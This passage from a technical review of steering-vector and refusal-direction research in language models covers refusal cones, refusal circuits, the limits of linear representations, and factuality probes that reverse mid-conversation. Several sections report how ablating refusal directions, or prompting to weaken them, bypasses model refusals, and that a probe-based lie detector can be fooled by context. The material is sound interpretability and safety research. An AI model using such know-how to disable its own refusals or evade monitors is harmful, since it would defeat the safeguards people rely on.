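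They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take n vectors b₁, …, bₙ, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. The cone they span contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

The λs can't be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and tried each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone did much worse as they added dimensions, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. They suggest that large models have more room for these directions, since each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen 2.5 model they used and 1,536 in the smallest.

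A cone shows that more than one direction can control refusal, but not that the model has several mechanisms for refusing. In the three-number example, suppose again that later layers use only the sum of the first and third numbers, and that the model refuses when this sum exceeds 7. For (2, 5, 4) the sum is 6, and adding 2 to either the first or the third number produces a refusal. For (3, 7, 5) the sum is 8 and the model refuses. Removing (1, 0, 0) lowers the sum to 5 and removing (0, 0, 1) lowers it to 3, so either removal ends the refusal. Every direction between these two also passes both tests. The example therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal depends only on one sum.

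### Why directions at right angles can interact

People often assume that directions at right angles are independent. At a single layer this is correct. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its projection on r exactly as it was:

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h

The next layer, however, receives the altered activation and may compute something different from it. Suppose this layer adds twice the first number to the third, so that it turns (2, 5, 4) into (2, 5, 8). Removing (1, 0, 0) beforehand gives the layer (0, 5, 4), which it passes on unchanged. The projection on (0, 0, 1) is 4 in both runs before this layer, but afterwards it is 8 in the normal run and 4 in the altered one.

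Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, then tracked both directions through the network on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer examined. Because the comparison covers all these layers, it also catches effects that arise through later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized such changes in their search, so the directions they found are only approximately independent, and only at the last token of the prompt.

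Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new one worked less well than those before it. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, whereas removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not. This suggests that the new directions were more than variants of the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether prompts could reduce the presence of the best new direction, in case it was only an artefact of the search. Some prompts did, and they got round the model's refusals 36% of the time.

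They conclude from this that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The three-number example suggests a weaker reading. If no layer mixes the first and third numbers, removing one leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing either alone. The two directions would then count as independent (apart from a slight change in the activation's length) and their effects would add up, but the model would still base its decision on one sum. Representational independence shows that two inputs don't affect each other, but not whether they feed into separate mechanisms.

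### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed separate difference-in-means vectors for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests that are missing information, tasks the model cannot do and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B the vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The vectors for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

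Joad and colleagues found that adding any of these vectors had much the same effect. They built a test set on which the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every vector raised both rates to at least 92%. The rates were similar partly because the model refuses nearly everything at that steering strength, but they were also similar at lower strengths. The other models showed exceptions, such as the vector for incomplete requests, which hardly changed Qwen's refusal rates.

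The vectors differed more in how they made the model refuse. The one for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests made it curtly express confusion. Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features active across the categories, along with a longer tail specific to one or a few. Adding directions built from the refusal features again raised refusals of every kind, while random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

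The directions did differ in their effects when removed. On a mixed set of harmful requests that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any one category changed at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together changed 81%. The combined direction is still a single direction, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that any refusal direction will work equally well than against the idea that one direction can control most refusals.

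Even this version of the claim fails for GPT-OSS-20B, a recent open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions on a varied set of harmful requests. Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt changed 4% of refusals, and removing the one from the last token of the reasoning changed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning changed 88%, but only because the model's answers became incoherent. Without a check on coherence, this direction would have seemed to pass the necessity test.

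### Tracing an added vector

Vectors that point in such different directions might have such similar effects because they all act through the same parts of the later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B by following refusal vectors from the layer where they were added, through the later layers, to the output.

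Cheng and colleagues used a form of activation patching, in which a researcher runs the same model under two conditions and copies one internal quantity from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the quantity carries some of the difference between the runs. Earlier studies usually compared two texts, such as two sentences with different names. Cheng and colleagues compared the same text with and without the steering vector, so any difference had to come from the vector.

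They patched individual connections rather than whole components. The input to any attention head or MLP is a sum of what earlier components wrote, and each term in that sum is a connection. One term can therefore be changed without changing the others, for example what one head contributes to the input of one later MLP.

To score the effect, they used the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before the model converts them into probabilities. If y is the token that the steered model would write next and y* the one that the unsteered model would write, the measure is

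m = logit(y) − logit(y*)

Trying every connection separately would take too long, since from the steering layer onwards there are 8,790 of them in Gemma, 124,441 in Llama and 195,865 in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients:

effect of the connection from u to v ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · average(∂m/∂v)

Here u is the earlier component's output, and ∂m/∂v measures how sensitive m is to small changes in the later component's input. A connection scores highly if steering changes what passes along it and the later component's response to that change matters for the next token. The average covers ten steering strengths between zero and full strength, because the sensitivity can change as steering gets stronger.

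A refusal is many tokens long, and the two runs would soon produce different texts if each generated its own. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave both runs the same answer, token by token, and calculated the scores for the next token at each position. They skipped positions where both runs predicted the same token.

Next they took the highest-scoring connections and kept those that lay on an unbroken path from the steering layer to the output. This set is the circuit. To test it, they steered the model but held all connections outside the circuit at their unsteered values. The circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the full effect that remains:

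faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no steering)) / (m(full steering) − m(no steering))

About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to reach a faithfulness of 85%. The remaining connections carried almost none of the effect on their own. Most connections after the steering layer therefore contribute little to transmitting the vector, though 11% of Llama's connections is still 13,500. Faithfulness is measured one token at a time, given the beginning of the steered answer, so it doesn't show that the circuit alone could write a whole refusal.

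### Different vectors, the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues repeated the tracing in Gemma and Llama with two more refusal vectors. They trained one to make example answers more probable and the other to make the model prefer one answer to another. The cosine similarities between the three vectors in each model were only 0.10 to 0.42, so one vector accounts for 1% to 18% of another's squared length.

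Their circuits nevertheless overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the size of the smaller circuit, so a small circuit entirely within a larger one counts as a complete overlap. In a harder test, the model was steered with one vector while only the circuit found for another was kept active. Most of the effect remained in every combination, whereas random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of it.

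The three-number example shows how this can happen. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.33, but each raises the sum of the first and third numbers by 2. They differ only in the second number, which the later layers don't respond to. Researchers choose refusal vectors because they produce refusal, so these vectors must share whatever the later layers respond to, but can differ in everything else. This would also explain Joad's finding that many directions act as one control, although Cheng and colleagues did not trace vectors for different kinds of refusal.

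Using the same gradients, they also set most of each vector's entries to zero and kept those to which the output was most sensitive. They could zero about 85% of the entries in Gemma's vectors, 88% in Qwen's and 96% in Llama's with little loss. Zeroing entries at random caused noticeable loss much sooner, from around 40%. The remaining entries in the three vectors overlapped more often than chance would predict.

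A vector can still steer a model away from refusal after it has mostly stopped steering it towards refusal. In the extreme case, Llama's difference-in-means vector kept only 9 of its 3,072 entries. Subtracting it still suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, but adding it had almost no effect, and the model answered 95.5% of harmless requests as usual. The distribution of the vectors' entries doesn't make such a small group stand out. In four other models, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that the entries of the refusal direction roughly followed a bell curve around zero, with between one and eight outliers.

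### Where to look and what to copy

Cheng and colleagues next asked which parts of attention transmit the vector. An attention head does two separate jobs. For each token it computes a query and compares it with a key from that token and from every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight the other token receives, and the weights add up to one. This is the query-key circuit, which determines where the head looks. The head then takes a value from each token, averages the values according to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream. This is the value-output circuit, which determines what the head copies. Leaving out normalisation, the head's output at token i is

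output_i = Σ_j A_ij h_j W_OV

where A_ij is the weight on token j, h_j is that token's activation and W_OV is the matrix that turns an activation into what the head writes.

A steering vector could work by changing the attention weights, so that the model attends more to the dangerous part of a request, or by changing what the heads copy (the value-output route). Cheng and colleagues tested these routes by blocking one at a time. To block the first, they ran the model without steering before each new token, stored its attention weights, and used them in the steered run. To block the second, they did the same with the values. They averaged the loss of performance over three models and two tasks, which were producing refusals of harmless requests and suppressing refusals of harmful ones.

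| Route closed to the steering vector | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (query-key) | 8.83% |
| Everything heads copy (value-output) | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Freezing every attention weight reduced the vector's effect by between 3% and 15%, depending on the model and the task, so the vector hardly needs to change which tokens the heads attend to. The losses for the other routes are much larger, and they add up to more than 100% because the routes interact. An MLP, for instance, responds to what a head has copied as well as to the vector itself.

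The vector could influence the stored attention weights only indirectly, through the text of the answer. The unsteered run received the answer that the steered model had written so far, so once that answer began with an apology, the weights could reflect the apology.

### The steering value vector

The result for attention weights has a simple mathematical explanation. Cheng and colleagues add the same vector s, multiplied by the strength α, to the activation of every token. The head's output becomes

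Σ_j A_ij (h_j + αs) W_OV = Σ_j A_ij h_j W_OV + α s W_OV

The attention weights drop out of the last term because they sum to one, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whichever tokens the head attends to. Every head after the steering layer therefore writes its own fixed vector into the residual stream, in addition to what it copies from the text.

Normalisation complicates this only slightly. Before attention, the model divides each activation by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. If γ is the list of these numbers and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, the fixed vector is

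svv = (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

This is the head's steering value vector. The head writes a positive multiple of it, and only the size of the multiple depends on the text. In the experiments above, removing only these vectors reduced performance by 47%, nearly three quarters of the loss from blocking the whole value-output route.

The derivation also suggests a limit to the finding, since the attention weights drop out because the vector is present at every token. If the vector were added at a single token, the attention weights would determine which later tokens received it, and the query-key circuit could matter much more.

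Steering value vectors are easier to interpret than the vector they come from. A technique called the logit lens multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix, which shows the tokens whose scores the vector would raise most. Applied to one of Gemma's trained refusal vectors, it gave junk such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". Applied to the steering value vector that head 1 of layer 16 computes from the same refusal vector, it gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". This head produced similar words for all three refusal vectors. Another head promoted the opposite of harm-related words, which worked against the steering. The clearest examples make the method look slightly better than it is, because Cheng and colleagues picked them by hand from the top 20 tokens, and the full lists also contain many unrelated fragments.

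### A signal that no small group of heads carries

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) studied a different task and found no compact set of components responsible for it. They trained seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a steering vector to their activations and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, named the concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on unmodified runs. Before training, the models rarely detected any vectors.

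Fonseca Rivera and Africa looked for the attention heads responsible for detection in Gemma 2 9B. Disabling the five most important heads in any one later layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, but attention as a whole was necessary. When they held the output of attention at its unsteered values in all 13 layers after the injection, the detection signal fell to or nearly to its level without steering. Doing this in fewer layers weakened the signal only partly.

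They could describe how the direction of the shift between the steered and unsteered runs changed with depth. They defined a detection direction as the average shift at the last layer, taken over many concepts. At layer 28, where they added the vectors, the shifts for new concepts had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with this direction. The similarity rose without a jump at any layer, reaching about 0.75 by layer 41, so the shifts for quite different concepts ended up pointing largely the same way. The share of the shift's squared length along the detection direction grew from about 4% to 56%.

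A single formula, Av + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector, predicted the shift at the last layer from the added vector v. For new concepts, the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real shift, compared with 0.44 for a prediction that only rescaled v. Adding the predicted shift directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, nearly the same as the full steered run (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309, both below the 0.348 of a run without steering. The layers in between therefore turn the vector into the shift that triggers detection.

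The contrast with refusal is real but smaller than it seems. Cheng and colleagues asked how few connections are sufficient, while Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked whether a few heads are necessary. A circuit with thousands of connections could easily keep working without five heads, so refusal might pass their test too. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and Africa added their vectors only at the last token of the prompt. They also froze the whole output of attention, so their experiment can't distinguish the effect of where the heads attend from the effect of what they copy.

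Cosine similarity also mattered much more for detection than for refusal. PCA vectors for the same concepts had a similarity of 0.29 with the training vectors, and the model detected 1% of them. Refusal vectors shared a circuit even when they were no more similar than that. This is probably because Cheng and colleagues selected or trained each of their vectors to change refusal, while nobody selected the PCA vectors for their effect on the detector.

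### Before the injection and after the first token

From a direction, we can predict what steering the model along it will do. If we also trace its path through later layers, we can predict which connections can be held fixed without stopping the effect, what each head will write, and whether a different-looking vector will act the same way. Tracing the path can also help settle disputes that behaviour leaves open. For example, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into two components. One produces evasive answers and has a steady effect from layer 9 onwards, while the other produces safety warnings and has an effect only from layer 20. The paper takes these different depths as evidence for two separate circuits. Tracing each component's connections would test that more directly, since two signals that start at different depths could still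 meet later.

Cheng's paths start at the layer where the vector enters, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical up to that point. They therefore show what later layers do with the vector, but not how the model recognises a request as harmful or which heads and MLPs write the refusal direction. They also don't explain how training produced the direction, and safety training may well change a model along several directions at once. Cheng and colleagues tried only one steering layer per model, and they didn't examine the MLPs closely, although about half of the most important connections lead into them.

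The path also continues beyond the last layer, from one generated token to the next. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traced a harmfulness direction in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Adding the vector at layer 10 made refusal tokens about five times more probable at that layer, but the effect faded within roughly two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the same vector again for every token the model generated brought refusals back. In that model, the vector could not produce a refusal in one pass through the network, and its influence built up over the course of the answer.

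## One vector that produces four behaviours: a test of linearity

Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors pointing in quite different directions can act on a model in almost the same way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built the opposite case, a single direction that produces four different behaviours depending on how far one pushes along it. Hewitt published the note in November to warn interpretability and safety researchers, many of whom treat the hypothesis as a source of intuitions as well as a claim to test.

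Hewitt tests the parts of the hypothesis about length and addition. Chris Olah called these "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in a 2024 update on Anthropic's interpretability research. Intensity here can also mean the model's confidence. If a text is probably about Monday, the activation should extend less far in the Monday direction than if the text names the day.

Both parts lead to predictions about steering. A stronger push along one direction should produce more of the same behaviour, and the sum of two steering vectors should produce both behaviours.

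### Two experiments

Hewitt trained the steering vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The training data for a task pair requests with responses that show the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the vector until the steered model finds those responses probable. A penalty keeps the steered model close to the original. In outline, the quantity to minimise is

loss(v) = −log p(response | request, steering by v) + β · KL

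KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the steered model's predictions differ from the unsteered model's, and β sets how heavily training penalises that difference. Without this penalty, training could settle on a vector that produces the intended behaviour but badly damages the model's other behaviour.

The tasks are ordinary goals for steering. In one, the model has to answer requests such as "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop" with text that another language model judges negative in sentiment. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched to negative here because normal answers already tend to be slightly positive.

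In the first experiment, Hewitt found one direction v and four strengths α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model toward the first task alone, adding α₂v steers it toward the second alone, and so on. Increasing the strength therefore replaces one behaviour with another. In the second experiment, v₁ steers the model toward one task and v₂ toward another, but their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

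A few artificial neurons are enough to produce both effects. Many neurons in an MLP output roughly zero until their input x passes a threshold, after which the output rises. Three such neurons can be combined into

b(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

This is 1 at x = 2 and 0 for any x below 1 or above 3. A second group with thresholds 3, 4 and 5 responds only between 3 and 5. If the first group triggers negative sentiment and the second triggers another behaviour, pushing x to 2 produces negative sentiment, while pushing it to 4 produces only the other behaviour.

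For the second experiment, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and let the next layer compute three quantities from an activation (x, y):

| Behaviour | Formula | v₁ | v₂ | v₁ + v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | max(0, x − y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | max(0, y − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It was clear before that somebody could build a network like this. Hewitt shows that common language models, though not built for this purpose, already respond this way to some vectors, and that gradient descent can find those vectors.

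### From the experiments to the conclusion

The argument against relying on the hypothesis has four steps:

1. If concepts correspond to directions as the hypothesis states, more of a concept's direction means more of the concept, and the sum of two concepts' directions means both concepts.
2. A vector that steers a model well for a behaviour is a direction of the relevant kind.
3. Some vectors that steer well produce a different behaviour at a different strength, or an unrelated one when added together.
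4. So researchers should not count on either scaling or addition.

The weak point is the inference that a vector that steers well is a direction of the relevant kind. Olah describes how the model represents a concept that is present in the text, whereas Hewitt starts with a vector that somebody has constructed and asks what it does. Even if every concept has a direction, an effective direction need not belong to a concept.

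In the two-number example, suppose x and y are themselves concepts, each represented perfectly linearly, so that an activation of (1, 1) means that both are present. The representation then obeys composition as addition exactly, but the third behaviour still appears only for the sum, because the next layer processes the two numbers non-linearly. Hewitt accurately describes the result as "highly non-linear processing of activation directions", which is a claim about what the network does with a vector. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore accept both experiments. However, this makes the hypothesis much less useful to people who steer models, because they need to know what later layers will do with the vector and can't work that out from the fact that the representation is linear.

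### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

Hewitt expects a related objection that vectors found by optimisation, unlike difference-in-means vectors or sparse autoencoder features, are too unnatural to reveal anything about the features a model uses.

There is a good case for this. A difference-in-means vector summarises how activations differ between two sets of texts, and it is computed without using the model's output. If adding the vector then changes the output, that confirms a prediction. A trained vector changes the output because it was trained to. With thousands of adjustable numbers, training may well find a vector that causes a reaction no normal text would cause. Similarly, a nonsensical suffix jailbroke Vicuna, but nobody would call that string the model's representation of compliance. Hewitt mentions Africa's essay *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors* (2026), which argues in part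 that difference-in-means vectors are in a sense natural, and Hewitt grants that "there's something to this intuition".

Hewitt nevertheless rejects the objection, arguing that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that adding it doesn't necessarily produce a natural state. Trained vectors also steer better, do less damage to text quality and affect other behaviours less. Hewitt thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and allows that such a definition may exist.

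The point about performance is weaker than the rest. Training selects vectors for steering well, so their success at steering is weak evidence that the model uses them. If "natural" means "present when the concept is present", detection is the more relevant test, and difference in means did best at detection in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

Other evidence favours Hewitt. Two of the three refusal vectors that shared a circuit in Cheng's experiments were trained, so training doesn't have to produce an unusual mechanism. Steering vectors other than Hewitt's are also hard to match to a feature. Shukla tried four ways of making steering vectors, and the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases with any of them.

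Neither finding answers the objection for a vector trained to produce four behaviours at four strengths, which is a much stranger requirement than producing refusals. Tracing the connections it acts through would be a sensible test. If α₁v acts through the same connections as an ordinary vector for negative sentiment, and α₂v through those of an ordinary vector for the second task, then Hewitt's direction gives access to mechanisms the model normally uses. If the connections are different, the objection is much stronger.

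### The weak and strong claims

Hewitt takes the distinction between the weak and strong forms of the hypothesis from a 2024 essay by Smith, and accepts that the experiments don't rule out the weak form, which requires only some concepts to be linear. The experiments don't strictly refute the strong form either, because negative sentiment could have a well-behaved direction of its own as well as a share in Hewitt's peculiar one. Refuting the strong form would take a concept with no well-behaved direction. Hewitt mentions small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences, which learned a non-linear, "onion-like" code for position. Those networks are very different from current language models. The circle of weekdays is an example closer to current models, but Hewitt points out that linear methods can still read it.

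The experiments do refute a less often stated working assumption, that once a vector steers well, one can strengthen it, weaken it or combine it with others and roughly predict the effect. There was already some evidence against the part about combining vectors. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer robustly for several concepts at once, although both groups also proposed improvements.

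A successful steering experiment shows that later layers respond to a particular vector, at a particular strength, by producing a particular behaviour. Before concluding that the model represents the concept by that vector, we would also want evidence that the vector's direction appears in normal runs when the concept is present, that the behaviour changes gradually over a range of strengths, and that removing the direction removes the behaviour. The refusal direction meets more of these conditions than most other directions do.

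Even then, the concept's name may be too broad. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models as the models filled in questionnaires about risk and performed risky tasks. They built their vectors in nine ways and found that largely separate directions controlled what the models reported about themselves and what they did. Someone who tested a vector only on the questionnaires could easily have misnamed it "risk-taking".

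### When the same vector helps on one question and hurts on the next

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between questions. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each question separately in 40 datasets. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues warn that some vectors may work because of accidental features of the prompt, such as whether the desired answer is labelled A or B.

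Braun investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions. One question tests for short-sightedness by offering the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and recorded how much steering changed this difference. If the difference fell, steering had backfired on that question.

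Two measurements on the training data predicted how well steering would work. One is directional agreement. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in a training pair, and v is the steering vector, then

agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, v) over all pairs

In the three-number example, the differences (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 2) average to v = (2, 0, 2), and their agreement is 0.94. The differences (2, 6, 2) and (2, −6, 2) have the same average, but their agreement is only 0.43. Averaging discards the disagreement, so the agreement can't be worked out from v alone.

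The other measurement is the discriminability index, d′. It compares the projections of the two groups of activations on the steering direction:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The plus sign marks answers with the behaviour, the minus sign marks answers without it, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the projections of the first section's honest and dishonest texts both have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2.83 and the two groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 4, d′ falls to 0.71 and many honest texts lie on the dishonest side, but the steering vector is unchanged because the means are the same.

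Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and a higher d′. Braun also built vectors from seven variations of the training prompts. These pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one was generally easy to steer with the others. The difficulty of steering therefore seems to depend mainly on the behaviour rather than on the wording of the prompts.

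Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line is a poor approximation to the way the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but low agreement could also come from a badly defined concept. For example, a dataset called "short-sightedness" may mix questions about money, health and politics that the model represents separately, each with its own linear direction. A correlation across 36 datasets can't distinguish between these explanations, but either is a reason to check agreement and separation before trusting a vector.

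### Predicting which concepts and layers will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a different check, which applies the logit lens to the activations at every layer. Billa gave models prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and calculated for each layer

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score at layer ℓ

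Billa calls this linear accessibility. It requires no training, and a single run per prompt covers every layer.

To measure steering, Billa added a difference-in-means vector for a chosen answer and recorded the increase in that answer's probability. Across 24 matched pairs of answer classes, each pair's highest accessibility at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. (A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the items in the same order.) Besides predicting which concepts could be steered, accessibility predicted which layer to use within one concept, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

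In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, and accessibility peaked at 0.70. Concepts involving odd and even numbers mostly had an accessibility below 0.05 and hardly responded to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, accessibility for arithmetic was zero up to layer 19, then rose to 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23. Steering the same model towards "Paris" at layer 22 made it complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", whereas steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

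The correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Concepts with no accessibility at any layer usually can't be steered at all, and a cluster of such cases raises the correlation. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, it dropped to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Accessibility and steering effects also both increase with depth. When Billa controlled for depth in Gemma, a correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The layer with the highest accessibility was the best one to steer, or nearly as good, for four of five types of prompt. For geography it was layer 25, where the vector had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

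Billa distinguishes three situations. If even a small trained network can't recover the answer from an activation, the information isn't there yet and no steering method will work. If the network can recover it but the logit lens can't, the information is there in a form the output matrix can't use, and difference in means fails. If the logit lens can recover it, difference in means works. Billa describes the middle case as a non-linear encoding, but this fits poorly with another of the paper's results. A linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. At least some of the information was therefore encoded linearly even in those early layers, but wasn't yet aligned with the output.

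Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 responded best to steering about 40% of the way through the network, whereas Billa preferred late layers. One explanation is that the two groups steered for very different things. Billa's vectors had to raise the score of one particular token, and the most direct way to do that is to write the token into the residual stream shortly before the output. Panickssery and colleagues steered for behaviours such as corrigibility, which no single token expresses, so later layers have to turn the vector into a suitable answer. Billa's test on refusal fits this explanation, since difference in means separated the classes well at the middle layer of a small Llama model and steering worked there. The best layer evidently depends on the concept, as does how the concept's direction changes from layer to layer.

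### A direction that reverses during a conversation

All these checks use short, separate prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction for factuality through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, attached both possible answers to each, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to distinguish factual answers from false ones. Their margin score adds up the differences over all questions q:

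margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score. The margin is positive when factual answers lie further in the factual direction than the other answers, and negative when the order is reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues reversed a "factual" direction with a simple prompt. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. By the end, false answers to new science questions lay further along the direction than true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed. One explanation is that the probe had always measured which answer the model was supposed to give, which matches the factual answer outside a game like this.

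They therefore retrained the probe on examples that included opposite day, to find a direction that separated fact from falsehood in both settings. They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new direction stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way:

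| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues added the more clear-cut case of chakras because the "factual" answer to whether a model has experiences is open to dispute. Conversations had similar effects whether Gemma had taken part in them or only received a script written by another model. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. When the script was a debate between two copies of a model, arguing for and against being conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is playing a role, not that its knowledge has changed.

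The reversal began about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first became readable, and persisted through the later layers. It was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version. If larger models generally adapt more to context, results from small models will overstate how stable these directions are in larger ones.

Linearity still holds in a narrow sense, because the same direction separates the two groups of answers even after they switch sides, but the direction's label is no longer correct. A lie detector built on this direction would have classified the claims about chakras as factual at the very time the model was making them.

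Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model before it answered, and found that the same intervention could change its answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. They tried only a few conversations and steered at different tokens from the ones where they had measured factuality, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reversed direction caused the reversed effect. Still, the result means that a vector tested only on isolated questions may push a model the wrong way in the middle of a long conversation.

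## Mathematical concepts followed from layer to layer

A direction for factuality can reverse during a conversation. To measure drift, researchers instead keep the texts the same and compare a concept's direction at different layers. Gangloff (2026) did this in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* for mathematical concepts such as ring, metric space and proof by induction. These concepts have exact definitions and relations to one another. For example, every field is a ring, whereas the relation between envy and regret can't be stated as precisely.

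The study draws on 201 concepts: 101 structures such as group and tree, 35 techniques, 24 constructions such as the quotient ring, 18 particular objects such as the integers, 14 properties and operations, and 9 theorems. No experiment uses all 201, and the test of how well the vectors distinguish concepts uses 136. Gangloff studied four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama, and the fourth is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the base for one of them.

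### Building and centring the vectors

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept, with instructions not to name it (38% of the texts name it anyway). After a judge had dropped texts that didn't really use the concept, 35 to 90 remained. Gangloff ran them through each model and recorded the activation of the last token at every layer. The vector for a concept c is then

v_c = μ_c − μ̄

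where μ_c is the average activation on the texts about c, and μ̄ is the average of all the concepts' averages. This is a difference-in-means vector with the rest of the bank as the comparison group, and subtracting μ̄ is called centring.

Centring matters because all these texts are mathematical. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, texts on other subjects average (0, 0), and four mathematical concepts average (6, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). Measured from (0, 0), the vectors (6, 0) and (5, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because both mostly reflect what mathematical texts have in common. Subtracting the mean of the four averages, (5, 0), turns these vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

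The real vectors behaved much like this. When Gangloff built them against a single set of comparison texts, their average cosine similarity with one another was 0.68 to 0.84, and centring reduced it to about zero. The component that centring removes is also visible in steering, where uncentred vectors at very high strength made a model write almost nothing but connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let".

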